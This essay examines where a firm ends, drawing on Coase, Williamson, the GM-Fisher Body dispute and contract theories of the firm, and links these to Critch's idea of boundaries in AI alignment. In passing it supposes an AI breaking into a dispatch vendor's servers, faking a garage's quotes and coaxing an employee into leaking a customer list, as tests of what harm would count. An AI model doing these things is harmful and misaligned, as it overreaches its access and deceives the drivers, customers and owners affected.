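# Where a Firm Ends: Firm Boundaries, Corporate Personhood and Limited Liability as Lines an AI Might Respect

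## Firms, companies and the idea of a boundary

A firm is an organization that produces or trades under common direction, such as a bakery, a law partnership, or a car maker with plants on four continents. Economists and lawyers have long argued about where a firm ends, mostly for practical reasons. A creditor wants to know whose property can be seized. A competition authority has to decide whether two companies that agree on a price are separate firms. A driver who delivers parcels in a company's uniform may not know who employs them.

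AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, gives a newer reason to ask where a firm ends. Critch (2022) argued in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that whether AI drives humanity extinct depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind and those around territories and computer networks. People, cells and countries all have boundaries in Critch's sense. Firms are a harder case, partly because people commonly use one word for both the working organization and the company in the legal register.

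### Organizations and register entries

A legal entity is a body that courts treat as able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The most familiar kind is the company, which someone creates by filing papers and paying a fee to add it to a public register. A registered company has legal powers even if it doesn't make or sell anything. The extreme case is a shell company, which the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Definitions of terms* (2011) defines as having no or nominal operations and few or no assets apart from cash. These definitions apply to companies that register shares with the commission, which is the US stock-market regulator.

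One firm may also consist of fifty companies, with one holding the brand, another holding the lease on the headquarters and the rest spread over the countries where the firm trades, while a single management runs them all as one business. And a firm may have no legal entity at all. Under the *Partnership Act 1890, Section 4*, people in partnership are collectively "a firm", but only in Scotland is that firm a legal person distinct from the partners. *Scottish partnerships*, a page of the British tax authority's manual, confirms that a partnership in England, Wales or Northern Ireland is not. So two accountants in Carlisle, England, and two in Dumfries, Scotland, can run identical practices under the same Act, but only the Dumfries practice is a legal person. The difference hardly matters for tax, because Parliament has legislated to treat the two alike.

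Scholars disagree about how firms and corporations are related. Robé (2021), in *Firms versus corporations*, argued that no corporation is a firm, because a firm is an organized economic activity and a corporation is the legal instrument people use to structure it. Deakin, Gindis and Hodgson (2021), in *What is a firm*, defined a firm as any individual or organization with a legally recognized capacity to produce goods or services for sale. On their view, every business corporation is a firm, though some firms are not corporations. Deakin, Gindis and Hodgson (2022), in *A further reply to Jean-Philippe Robé on the firm*, then checked how lawyers use the words in 54 articles from nine leading American law reviews. They set aside three articles about law firms. Of the remaining 51, 49 treated corporations as a type of firm, and two gave too little evidence either way.

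That is good evidence about usage, and few others seem to share Robé's position. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether an empty shell is a firm. A dormant company still counts if capacity makes a firm, but not if activity does. Activity seems the better guide to what an outsider could intrude upon, because a company with no staff, customers or operations has very little to disturb. Both camps agree that "firm" and "corporation" are not synonyms.

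### The legal vocabulary

Corporate personhood is the legal status that gives a company its capacities, and some further rights, separate from those of its owners. For example, the company still owns its warehouse if its founder dies. This status does not imply that the company has a mind.

Limited liability is the rule that a company's creditors cannot reach its owners' personal assets. Someone who pays $1,000 for shares can lose the $1,000 and no more. Personhood and limited liability usually arrive together, and people often take them for one thing, but the Scottish partnership has the first without the second. According to *Entity to be registered*, a page of the tax authority's guidance on value-added tax, the partnership itself owes its debts, but if its assets run out the partners owe the rest "jointly and severally", which means that a creditor can pursue any one of them for the whole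 sum. (A reverse rule, entity shielding, limits what the owners' personal creditors can take from the company.)

Companies can own other companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a company's affiliates as those that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. An affiliate in control is a parent, and one under control is a subsidiary. The SEC defines control broadly, as the power to direct management and policies, whether through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise". The merger-notification rules of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead use a numerical test, under which holding 50 percent or more of a company's voting shares is control. An investor with 30 percent whose votes decide every board election in practice could have control under the SEC's definition but fall short of the FTC's 50 percent. The FTC's test also allows firms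 to overlap in a way that people's bodies do not. If P and Q each own half of R, both are R's "ultimate parent", and R counts as part of both.

A parent company that controls a subsidiary by owning its shares does not, for that reason alone, own the subsidiary's assets, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). The parent is also generally not liable for the subsidiary's conduct. In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Court ruled that a parent could bear derivative liability for a subsidiary's polluting facility only where a court may "pierce the veil", that is, hold owners liable despite the company's separate legal status.

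An invented example shows how these rules divide what looks like a single delivery business. Northline Inc. owns all the shares of Northline Vans Ltd, which owns 40 vans. One depot is a franchise with its own owner, who pays to trade under the Northline name. The drivers are contractors. An outside vendor runs the software that dispatches the vans.

A customer sees one firm, with one name on the vans and one website. Legally, Northline Inc. owns no vans. It is the parent of Northline Vans Ltd, which makes the two companies affiliates, but if the subsidiary runs up debts it can't pay, its creditors ordinarily have no claim on Northline Inc. The depot's owner has sold no shares, so whether Northline controls the depot "by contract, or otherwise" depends on how much the franchise agreement dictates. The software vendor isn't in Northline's ownership papers, but the vans would probably stop if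 the vendor's servers failed.

### Critch's definition

Critch uses "boundary" to mean something like a membrane, a physical or cognitive layer that separates a living system from its environment. It has to be more than an arbitrary constraint, a social norm or the system's own opinion about where it stops. A later post in the same series, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defines a living system more precisely as a part of the world in which a boundary approximately separates an inside from everything else in causal terms. Some of the boundary's features carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

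Four variables describe the state of the world at each moment. For a person they would be roughly these:

- **V**, the "viscera" or inside: organs, thoughts, memories.
- **A**, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls: speech and movement.
- **P**, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls: what reaches the eyes, ears and skin.
- **E**, the environment: everything else.

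The variables need not match separate regions of space, which matters for anything as scattered as a company. If the boundary were perfect, E could affect V only by way of P, and V could affect E only by way of A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

Infiltration = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

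"Mut" is conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows the variables after the bar would learn about one variable from another. "Agg" combines the results over time, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. Suppose an observer knows a person's present thoughts, actions and perceptions, and wants to predict her next thoughts and actions. Infiltration is how much it would help to know the state of the outside world as well. If it is zero, all the outside world's influence has come in through her senses. Exfiltration is how much knowing her thoughts would improve a forecast of the outside world for someone who already knows her actions, her perceptions and the current state of that world. If it is zero, her thoughts affect the world only through her actions. When both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

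An electrode that changed a person's thoughts without passing through her senses would count as infiltration, and a scanner that broadcast her thoughts would count as exfiltration. A visitor who persuades her does neither, however much he changes her mind, because he works through her eyes and ears. The measure therefore depends on how an influence reaches her and does not measure whether she welcomes it.

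Critch treats consent separately from whether something crosses a boundary. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses, but he does not count this as a violation if each cell's own decision process led it to open up.

Both measures also depend on a probability distribution over possible histories, which somebody has to supply. If no burglar tries an unlocked house, it will get as low a score for burglary as a vault. So a low score is informative only if the histories include serious attempts to get in.

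### Why boundaries might matter

Critch's main argument comes from bargaining theory. Economists represent what a player wants by a utility function, and the standard axioms fix that function only up to a change of scale and starting point (x → ax + b, with a > 0). Nothing in it marks a natural zero. Yet the best-known accounts of how two parties reach a deal need one. In John Nash's solution the parties settle on the deal that maximizes

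(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what each gets from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are what each falls back on if the talks fail. With 100 to divide and nothing to fall back on, they split it 50–50. Give the first party a fallback worth 20 and the split becomes 60–40. But if the second party can wreck that fallback while the talks are going on, the first party is back to 50. Nash himself acknowledged in 1953 that what happens outside a negotiation can depend on how people behave inside it.

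A fallback can therefore anchor a bargain only if something protects it. For many people, Critch observes, a home does this, because they can walk out, shut the door and carry on with their own lives. To find the fallback, he would look for a physical membrane around each party, then for a social convention that protects the membrane. Failing both, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to such a convention before knowing which side of the bargain they would be on. Northline has such a fallback when it bargains with a large retailer, since it can break off and deliver for other customers. That fallback would be worth very little if the retailer could switch off the scheduling software during the talks.

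His other reason is that outsiders can check a boundary more easily than a preference. They usually have to guess what someone wants from behavior, whereas mutual information and causation mean the same thing to every observer. Critch conjectures in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that respect for boundaries therefore tends to emerge as a common rule among very different systems, though he calls this speculation and has no theorem yet. But some preferences are openly visible too, such as those of a program whose source code anyone can read. And his four variables together describe the entire world in full detail, so nobody can compute infiltration exactly. Observers have to estimate it from a simplified picture, and they may simplify differently.

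### The missing example

Critch illustrates the idea of a boundary with a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. None of these is a company. He kept the same six examples in March 2023, when he restated the idea as the approximate causal separation of regions in physical or abstract space. Chipmonk (2023), who maintains the topic's page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reproduces that version. Critch comes closest to discussing a company in a passage about keeping one's love life out of the office, where he calls the workplace a "kind of living system" made up of people and their conventions.

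The omission may be an accident. A company's boundary looks like the arbitrary constraint that Critch wants to exclude, since people create it by filing a form and paying a fee. But people also agreed on national borders, and he accepts those, presumably because guards, customs posts and habit affect what crosses them. A firm has locked doors, passwords and managers who decide what comes in. It is fair to ask whether these control what enters a firm in the same way, and whether the boundary they enforce is close to the one recorded in the company register.

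An AI faces two questions about a firm's boundary: whether it marks something the AI should protect from intrusion, as it would a person's body or home, and whether it is a legal device that people can redraw to escape a constraint. Northline gives reason to worry about both. An AI that broke into the vendor's servers could halt the whole business without touching anything Northline owns. If a rule barred an AI from acting in some way for Northline Vans Ltd, Northline Inc. could register a new subsidiary, transfer the 40 vans to it, and have the AI act that way for the new company, with the same drivers on the same routes the next morning.

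## The firm as a way to avoid the costs of the market

Northline, the invented delivery business, can send its vans to an outside garage for repair or hire mechanics and do the repairs inside the firm. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why a business would do such work itself. Managers direct a great deal of production, yet economists of his time taught that prices coordinate it. On their account, if van repairs are worth more than they cost, somebody will offer them for sale, and no manager has to arrange it.

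### Direction in place of price

Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves some of that trouble, but the buyer rarely knows exactly what he will want later, so the contract has to leave the details open. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a trading partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract.

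An employer avoids much of it with a single agreement, in which a worker accepts a wage and promises to follow directions within certain limits. From then on, direction replaces price. In Coase's example, a workman who moves from one department to another goes because someone orders him to, and not because relative prices have changed. (Some economists deny that an employer has any authority that an ordinary customer lacks.)

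Directing people also costs money, and Coase thought the cost rose as a firm grew, because managers with more to organize make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm.

Suppose the garage charges Northline $300 for a typical repair, and Northline spends another $40 of staff time getting quotes and checking the bill. Its own mechanic could do the job for $310, plus $20 for supervision, so in-house repair is cheaper, at $330 against $340. Northline then brings its tire changes, bodywork and cleaning in-house under the same overstretched manager, and each addition makes supervision more expensive. If the other figures stay the same, Northline should stop adding work when supervision reaches $30 a job.

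### When contracts are not enough

Coase explained why firms exist but gave little help in predicting which transactions they would bring in-house. The American economist Oliver Williamson supplied most of that help from the 1970s onward. He started from two assumptions about people. Bounded rationality means that they try to act sensibly but cannot foresee everything, so their contracts have gaps. Opportunism means that some of them will exploit the gaps, by deceit if necessary. The problem arises only when both assumptions hold, because perfect foresight would let a contract cover every case, and perfectly honest partners could fill any gaps with a promise to be fair. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) summarizes his view that integration becomes attractive when trading exposes the parties to hazards that contracts cannot resolve.

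Williamson thought that three features of a transaction determine how serious those hazards are:

- Asset specificity is the share of an investment's value that would disappear if the relationship ended. A van can deliver for anyone, but a die that stamps the door of one car model is scrap to everybody else.
- Uncertainty is the chance that circumstances will change in ways the contract does not cover.
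- Frequency matters because a special arrangement for managing a relationship costs money to set up, and occasional dealings may never repay it.

Markets work well when assets are not specific, because either side can walk away. When assets are highly specific, dealings are frequent and the future is uncertain, Williamson expected hierarchy, in which one firm runs both sides. He placed hybrids between the two. In a hybrid, separate owners commit to each other, for example through a long-term contract with an arbitrator. Northline buys fuel on the market, has a hybrid relationship with its franchised depot, and runs its own vans by hierarchy.

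He also noticed that courts will hear two companies argue about the price of a part but generally refuse to hear the same argument between two divisions of one company, so head office has the final say. An outsider could use this as a rough sign of where a firm ends, but it would misplace Northline's boundary. The same managers run Northline Inc. and Northline Vans Ltd, but the two are separate legal persons and could in principle sue each other.

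### The printing press

Specific assets expose their owner to hold-up, in which a trading partner demands better terms because the assets are worth little outside the relationship. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrated this with a hypothetical printing press.

A owns the press and prints for a publisher, B, at $5,500 a day. The press's fixed cost, spread over its working life, is $4,000 a day, and running it costs another $1,500, so A just breaks even. If A moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth only $1,000 a day. A second publisher, C, would pay up to $3,500 a day for printing at the present site.

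Once A has installed the press, most of the fixed cost is gone whatever happens next. What A earns beyond the minimum needed to keep the press where it is goes by the name of quasi-rent:

5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day

B cannot seize all of that, because A could turn to C. The part at risk is the difference between what the two publishers would pay:

5,500 − 3,500 = $2,000 a day

So B can wait until the press is in place and then offer $3,501. A loses $1,999 a day but would lose slightly more by refusing. Without C, B could push the price down to $2,500, where A would do equally well by moving the press.

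A can also threaten to raise the price if B has a newspaper to print tonight and there is no other press in town. Anyone who expects such threats will hesitate to invest, or will insist on a long contract first. Another solution is for one firm to own both the press and the publishing house, so that there is no other party to hold up. Benjamin Klein later described this as an extension of Coase's theory in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), but Coase disagreed.

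### General Motors and Fisher Body

Their argument came to center on General Motors (GM) and its takeover of Fisher Body, which made GM's car bodies. The takeover, completed in 1926, was an example of vertical integration, in which a firm takes over another stage of its own production.

According to the story that Klein and colleagues made famous, GM and Fisher Body signed a ten-year contract in 1919. Fisher needed to invest in dies that fitted only GM's models and in plants close to GM's factories. To protect Fisher, GM promised to buy its closed bodies (those with a fixed roof) only from Fisher. The contract also protected GM by setting the price at cost plus 17.6 percent and requiring Fisher to charge GM no more than it charged others for similar work. Then demand for closed cars soared. Fisher supposedly responded by using too much labor and putting its plants far from GM's, since every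 extra dollar of wages or freight brought in another 17.6 cents. GM found this intolerable and bought Fisher.

Economists repeated the story for two decades. In April 2000 the *Journal of Law and Economics* published three papers attacking it and a defense by Klein. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, pointed out that GM had owned 60 percent of Fisher since 1919, so in 1926 it bought only the other 40 percent. His research assistant traced the body plants that Fisher built from 1922 to 1925 and found them near GM's own, in places such as Pontiac, Lansing and St. Louis. GM had paid for at least some of them. The Fisher brothers, who ran Fisher Body, also held senior posts at GM, and Coase thought it ludicrous to suppose that GM would keep promoting people who were cheating it.

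In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber questioned whether the investments were specific to GM at all, because closed car bodies in the 1920s still had wooden frames under a metal skin.

Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argued that GM bought Fisher in 1926 mainly to get the six brothers, who knew the closed-body business better than anyone at GM. He also gave other reasons. The two companies disagreed about where to build plants and who should pay for them. GM wanted to design bodies and chassis together. It also wanted Fisher's capacity for itself, while Fisher was building bodies for Chrysler, and it worried that a rival might get the remaining shares. On his account, the real hold-up came after the merger. Owning the plants did not stop GM from losing leverage to the brothers, by then its employees, who threatened in 1933–34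 to leave together unless they got stock options. GM gave them half of what they asked for.

Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, conceded that Fisher had generally built near GM up to 1924, and counted 12 of Fisher's 14 new plants there. But he argued that the contract then broke down. GM's output rose 42 percent in 1925 and another 48 percent in 1926, while closed cars rose from 43 percent of industry sales in 1924 to 72 percent in 1926. GM wanted a new body plant beside its Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. Fisher preferred to keep shipping Buick bodies from Detroit, 57 miles away. Alfred Sloan, then GM's president, later testified that buying the remaining 40 percent of Fisher was "a must".

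The debate depends partly on whether GM could have ordered Fisher to build at Flint. It could not until October 1924, because a voting trust held GM's shares in Fisher and the four trustees, two from each side, had to agree unanimously on how to vote them. Freeland argued that GM was free to use its majority once the trust expired, and that it would have done so if Fisher had been cheating. Klein replied that GM still named only half of Fisher's board and only two of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. Sloan also testified that GM had to respect the minority shareholders.

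The dispute also depends on what the brothers stood to gain. Freeland stressed that their pay had depended on GM's results since 1924. But by Klein's estimate they held about 20 percent of Fisher and less than 2 percent of GM, so moving profit from GM to Fisher would still have made them richer. As Fisher's majority shareholder, GM owned 60 percent of any overcharge anyway, a point in its favor that neither Freeland nor Klein makes much of. That share would not have recovered the money wasted on hauling car bodies from Detroit.

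Fisher did not generally put its plants far away, as was originally claimed. Whether there was a hold-up over Flint depends partly on how hold-up is defined. Both sides accept that Fisher resisted the new plant. Fisher had ordinary reasons to resist, since Detroit was its largest site and convenient for its other customers. Klein defines a hold-up as one side using a gap in the contract to take the other's quasi-rent, even if it breaks no promise. Flint may well qualify under that definition, though Sloan was recalling events from almost thirty years before, and historians disagree about whether the cost-plus price was still in force. GM paid about $136 million in stock for shares with a market value of $92 million, which is consistent with a payoff but also with GM badly wanting the brothers to stay.

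The years before the 1926 merger of GM and Fisher show more about where a firm ends than the merger does. GM owned most of Fisher but could not direct it, and some of Fisher's managers helped run GM. GM would have controlled Fisher from 1919 under the FTC's 50 percent test, but probably not until 1924 at the earliest under the SEC's test, which defines control as the power to direct management and policies. In July 1924 Pierre du Pont, GM's chairman, wrote to the eldest Fisher brother that he hoped the family would feel the two companies were "really one".

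### Evidence from other industries

One merger cannot show how often hold-up determines where firms end. Coase thought it seldom does. He had considered the idea as a student in 1932, but the businessmen he asked were unimpressed. They told him that a customer could buy the specialized equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. He also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames on highly automated machinery, much of it specific to GM. The company stayed independent and on good terms with GM for decades. Coase concluded that long contracts, together with each side's need for future business, usually deal with the problem.

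Studies with larger samples give Williamson and Klein more support. In a 1982 study of 133 components used by GM and Ford, Monteverde and Teece found that the more engineering effort a component needed, the more likely the car maker was to produce it in-house. Paul Joskow studied American power plants built next to coal mines, where plant and mine can hardly trade with anyone else. Some pairs had a common owner, and others had contracts lasting decades. Lafontaine and Slade surveyed the field in 2007 and found that most studies, across many industries, linked specific investments to vertical integration.

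This is fairly good evidence that asset specificity matters, but weaker evidence about why. Researchers can't observe what a transaction inside a firm would have cost in the market, or the reverse, so they rely on proxies such as engineering effort. Causation could also run the other way, because a firm that already owns its supplier can safely order specialized equipment. And the coal contracts support Coase about as well as Klein, since many of those mines and power plants did business without merging.

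### What AI agents might change

If transaction costs determine where firms end, cheap AI agents should change that boundary. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy. If these were the only costs to fall, Coase's rule would imply smaller firms. Some market costs might rise, however. Shahidi and colleagues warn that employers may receive too many applications when applying for a job costs nothing, and that sellers may make their prices harder to compare.

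In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider what limits a firm's size. Much of the limit seems to come from firms being made up of people, who communicate slowly and sometimes shirk. AI agents can pass information to each other almost instantly, and developers might design them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which firms can merge or split their capabilities. In that model, as the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm falls, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialists to a few large firms working across many industries.

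That argument holds only if AI agents do what the firm wants. Yet Hadfield and Koh themselves stress that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimizing for. A firm that has to check everything its agents do saves less on supervision than it first appears.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) accept in *The Headless Firm* that AI lowers both kinds of cost (this Klein is Tassilo, not Benjamin). They expect larger firms in fields where knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing. They expect firms to break up in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine, law and software, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients.

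Klein and Wieczorek's model depends on the number of connections between suppliers. If every supplier's system has to connect directly to every other, 10 suppliers need 45 connections and 100 need 4,950. If each connects once to a shared standard, 100 suppliers need only 100. But somebody still has to check the work, and the advantage disappears if most tasks require the suppliers' results to agree in detail. Klein and Wieczorek leave testing the model to later work. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

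A firm may also keep work in-house because someone has to be responsible for it. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a company can easily buy work from outside if checking the result costs little and someone else can take the blame for mistakes. An accounting firm might use an outside AI service to extract figures from invoices but sign the audit itself.

The predictions conflict because they make different assumptions about whether AI will reduce the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work within a firm. Coase made the same point about the telephone in 1937. It would shrink firms if it cut the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organizing. In the Northline example, suppose AI cuts the cost of supervising a repair from $20 to $5. If it also cuts the cost of dealing with the garage from $40 to $10, the garage becomes cheaper, at $310 compared with $315 for Northline's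 own mechanics. If the cost of dealing with the garage falls only to $30, Northline should keep its mechanics.

Which of these happens probably depends on what makes markets costly. AI should be good at reducing the effort of searching and drafting, and it may foresee more of the cases that a contract ought to cover. But it does much less about conflicts of interest. A publisher with a captive printer can cut its offer to $3,501 however little the contract cost to write. So the case for smaller firms is strongest where assets are easy to redeploy and results are easy to check, and weaker for something like a car body plant.

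### An edge that moves

On this account a firm has a real boundary, but nobody has a reason to preserve it for its own sake. Unlike a person's skin, it can move when prices change. Northline's boundary moves whenever it closes a workshop or hires a mechanic, and this wrongs nobody if the parties agree and keep their existing promises. Fisher Body ceased to exist as a company in 1926, when GM took over its assets and debts and gave its shareholders two-thirds of a GM share for each of their own. The Fisher brothers had bargained hard over these terms and then recommended them. By Critch's test, the takeover did not violate Fisher's boundary, because the company's own decision process opened it.

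An AI that makes outside repairs so cheap that Northline shuts its workshop has therefore not intruded on Northline. The mechanics may lose their jobs, which is a real harm, but respecting the firm's boundary would not prevent it. The AI would be intruding if it faked the garage's quotes, because Northline would then be moving its boundary on the basis of a lie.

Hold-up is harder to fit into Critch's scheme. B makes its $3,501 offer to A openly, so A's infiltration score need not rise. A still loses $1,999 a day because its fallback, C's offer, is poor. An AI purchasing agent that respected every firm's boundary could still treat captive suppliers this way, unless its designers also gave it a rule about fair dealing.

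## The firm as a web of contracts

Coase put the edge of a firm at the point where orders replace prices. There is no such point if a boss's order is only another kind of trade, as Armen Alchian and another American economist, Harold Demsetz, had argued six years before Alchian helped devise the printing-press example.

### The boss and the grocer

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Alchian and Demsetz argued that an employer has no more power over an employee than a shopper has over her grocer. A shopper can tell her grocer to sell her tuna instead of bread, and shop elsewhere if he won't. An employer can tell a secretary to type a letter instead of filing a document, and stop employing her if she won't.

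Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, explained why the comparison is awkward for Coase. An employer is unlikely to sue a worker who disobeys. At worst he will probably fire her, much as a business stops using an independent contractor whose work it dislikes. Yet nobody thinks a shopper and her grocer make up a firm.

### Why anyone needs a boss

Alchian and Demsetz still had to explain why firms exist. Their answer was team production, in which several people work together in a way that makes it impossible to tell how much each contributed. Their example was two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck.

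Suppose Ann and Ben load crates into Northline's vans and split the value of the work equally. For each of them, the strain of working hard is as bad as losing $40 a day. Each one who slacks reduces the value of the day's loading by $60.

| Who works hard | Value of the loading | Ann's share, less effort | Ben's share, less effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $400 | $160 | $160 |
| Only Ben | $340 | $170 | $130 |
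| Neither | $280 | $140 | $140 |

Ann saves $40 by slacking and loses only $30, her half of the missing $60. Ben faces the same choice, so both slack, and each ends up $20 worse off than if both had worked hard. Paying them by results doesn't help, because no one can tell from a total of $340 who slacked. In a team of ten, a slacker would bear only $6 of the loss.

Now Carla offers to watch them. She pays each loader $185 a day for working hard and replaces anyone who doesn't. After the cost of their effort, they have $145 each, $5 more than before, and Carla keeps the remaining $30 for a job she would have done for $25. She has reason to pay attention, because if Ann slacks while Carla isn't watching, Carla still owes $370 in wages but the loading is worth only $340.

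Alchian and Demsetz believed that the classic owner-run firm arises in this way. The owner watches the team, keeps what is left over, has a contract with each member, can change the membership, and can sell this whole position. The owner need not have hired the team. An article from the Mises Institute cites the economist Steven Cheung's example of gangs of workers who towed riverboats from the shore in China before communist rule and hired the overseer who whipped them.

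This is a good explanation of why somebody supervises, but a weaker one of where firms end. A delivery driver who works alone can't hide a lack of effort behind a team's output, since anyone can count the parcels. Hart also points out that independent businesses monitor each other through the market, for example by hiring auditors. Many arrangements are also hard to classify. *Why Firms Don't Exist?*, an essay on Cheung's work, mentions subcontractors who laid hardwood floors in Hong Kong and people who strung beads at home. Cheung saw little point in asking which of these arrangements were firms.

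### The company as a meeting point

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) agreed that contracts were the essence of the firm but thought that team production explained only a small part of it. A firm also has contracts with its suppliers, customers and lenders, and the same problems of trust and monitoring come up in all of them. They called the company a legal fiction, meaning an artificial construct that lets courts treat an organization as an individual, and said it serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among people. They said the same of universities, hospitals, cities and the US Post Office.

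Jensen and Meckling concluded that it makes "little or no sense" to try to separate what is inside a firm from what is outside. One of their examples is a product that fails after it is sold. The customer often has a right to satisfaction, so the relationship with the firm continues. They also warned against asking what a firm wants. Few people imagine that the wheat market has intentions, and Jensen and Meckling thought that a firm's behavior, like a market's, results from many people pursuing conflicting aims.

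Jensen and Meckling's main application explains an owner's spending and her reason to accept an audit without assuming that the firm has aims. Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $1 million. Every dollar of company money she spends on a lavish office costs her a dollar. If she sells 40 percent of the shares, it costs her only 60 cents, so she will probably spend more. Suppose the extra spending would reduce the company's value to $900,000. Buyers who foresee this will pay $360,000 for their shares instead of $400,000. Her remaining shares are then worth $540,000, so she has $900,000 in all. She bears the entire loss, though she also gets to enjoy the office. She therefore has a reason to offer the buyers an outside audit if it costs less than it saves.

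Jensen and Meckling admitted that their definition of the firm had "little substantive content" and valued it for the questions it raised. Hart thinks it mostly changes the terms of the debate. If a corporation is a standard-form contract, we still need to explain why two businesses would share one contract instead of each having its own. Companies spend heavily to merge and to break up, which would be odd if only the labels changed.

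### What an AI would owe a firm

Jensen and Meckling's account is economic, but it suggests a moral conclusion. If only people have interests, and a firm is a set of contracts among people, then anyone who wrongs a firm wrongs some of those people and nobody else. In the same way, a trader who spreads a false crop report cheats other traders but does no further wrong to the wheat market.

The same would hold for an AI that broke into the dispatch vendor's servers and stopped Northline's vans for a day. The drivers would lose pay and the customers would wait for their parcels. The depot's owner would lose trade, the vendor might owe compensation, and Northline's shareholders would lose some profit. Once the AI had counted all of these people, there would be no additional victim called Northline. (Philosophers who think an organization can hold views that none of its members holds may dispute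 this.)

An AI that reasoned this way would be hard to fool by reorganizing a company. If Northline Inc. moved the 40 vans to a new subsidiary, the same people would depend on them, and the AI would owe those people the same things as before. It also wouldn't count one loss twice, as it might if it treated Northline Vans Ltd and its parent as separate victims.

The AI would often have trouble finding the people, however, since Northline's shareholders might include pension funds with thousands of members. It would also need to learn from Northline's contracts and job descriptions who could give it permission. A driver can let it read his own phone but probably not the customer database. In practice, the AI would treat the company much as if it had a boundary and someone with the authority to grant access.

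The argument that a firm has no inside also has a gap. Jensen and Meckling showed that contracts cross any line one might draw around a firm, but they did not examine how influence travels along those contracts. A firm could consist entirely of contracts and still have an edge in Critch's sense, if outside influence reached the people who work there mostly through a few channels. Similarly, a cell has a membrane even though the cell and the fluid around it both consist of chemicals.

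### What employers can demand

The economist Scott Masten answered the grocer argument in 1988 by looking at employment law. As Hart summarizes him, employees owe their employer a loyalty and obedience that independent contractors do not. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (1988) adds a duty to disclose relevant information. A Northline mechanic who hears that a rival is courting Northline's biggest customer may have to tell his manager, while an outside garage can generally keep quiet. Employers also have a stronger claim to what their employees create. In the United States, an employer owns the copyright in software that an employee writes as part of the job, while an independent contractor generally keeps the copyright unless a signed document transfers it.

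Defenders of the contract view can reply that these are only terms of a contract, and Masten partly supports them. James (2001), in *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents*, quotes him as accepting that a detailed contract could reproduce the relationship between employer and employee. But the parties would have to copy out the entire case law, so they save a lot of work by agreeing on "employment", which already carries those rules. Hart made a similar point about firms. If contracts cost nothing to write, one company could agree to take orders from another and stay separate.

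Some employment law is mandatory, though. James describes the American rule that either side may end a job for any reason, and the exceptions to it. For example, an employer may not dismiss someone for her race or sex, and the two sides can't agree otherwise. A shopper, by contrast, can change grocers for any reason.

The threat of dismissal can give an employer power even when it is the only penalty. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, compares an employed computer specialist with an independent one. Both will work on the database if the client needs that today, but the contractor can decline or ask for more money without breaking a promise, while an employee who refuses breaks an agreement and may lose a job worth keeping. In Raith's model, the employer makes the job worth keeping by paying slightly more than is needed, on average, to compensate the employee for the work, and the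 employee obeys to keep the extra pay.

Workers may also have fewer alternatives than grocers do. Eric Posner (2021), in *The Economic Basis of the Independent Contractor/Employee Distinction*, argues that employees must make investments specific to one firm, which gives the firm market power over them. Hart emphasizes that an employer can take away the equipment an employee works with and give it to a replacement, whereas a grocer who loses one small customer still has his shop.

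Alchian and Demsetz were wrong that an employer has no more power than a shopper, but mostly right that the employer's power rests on an agreement the worker can end by leaving. Coase came to think that in 1937 he had overemphasized employment. Hart reports that by 1988 Coase considered it essential that a firm have many contracts with different people who cooperate.

The special duties of employees don't convincingly mark the firm's boundary either. A boundary around everyone who owes Northline loyalty as an employee would include the mechanics but exclude the drivers, who are contractors. But those duties do affect how an AI should behave. If it coaxed a mechanic into handing over the customer list, it would lead him to break a duty to his employer, whereas asking a grocer for his prices would involve no such breach.

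### People who signed nothing

Some features of a company affect people who never agreed to them, which is a harder problem for the contract view. Jensen and Meckling treated limited liability as a term that lenders accept for a price. If every General Motors shareholder were liable for the company's debts, each would have to keep track of those debts and the other shareholders' wealth. They argued that it could easily be cheaper for GM to pay its creditors more interest and let them bear the risk.

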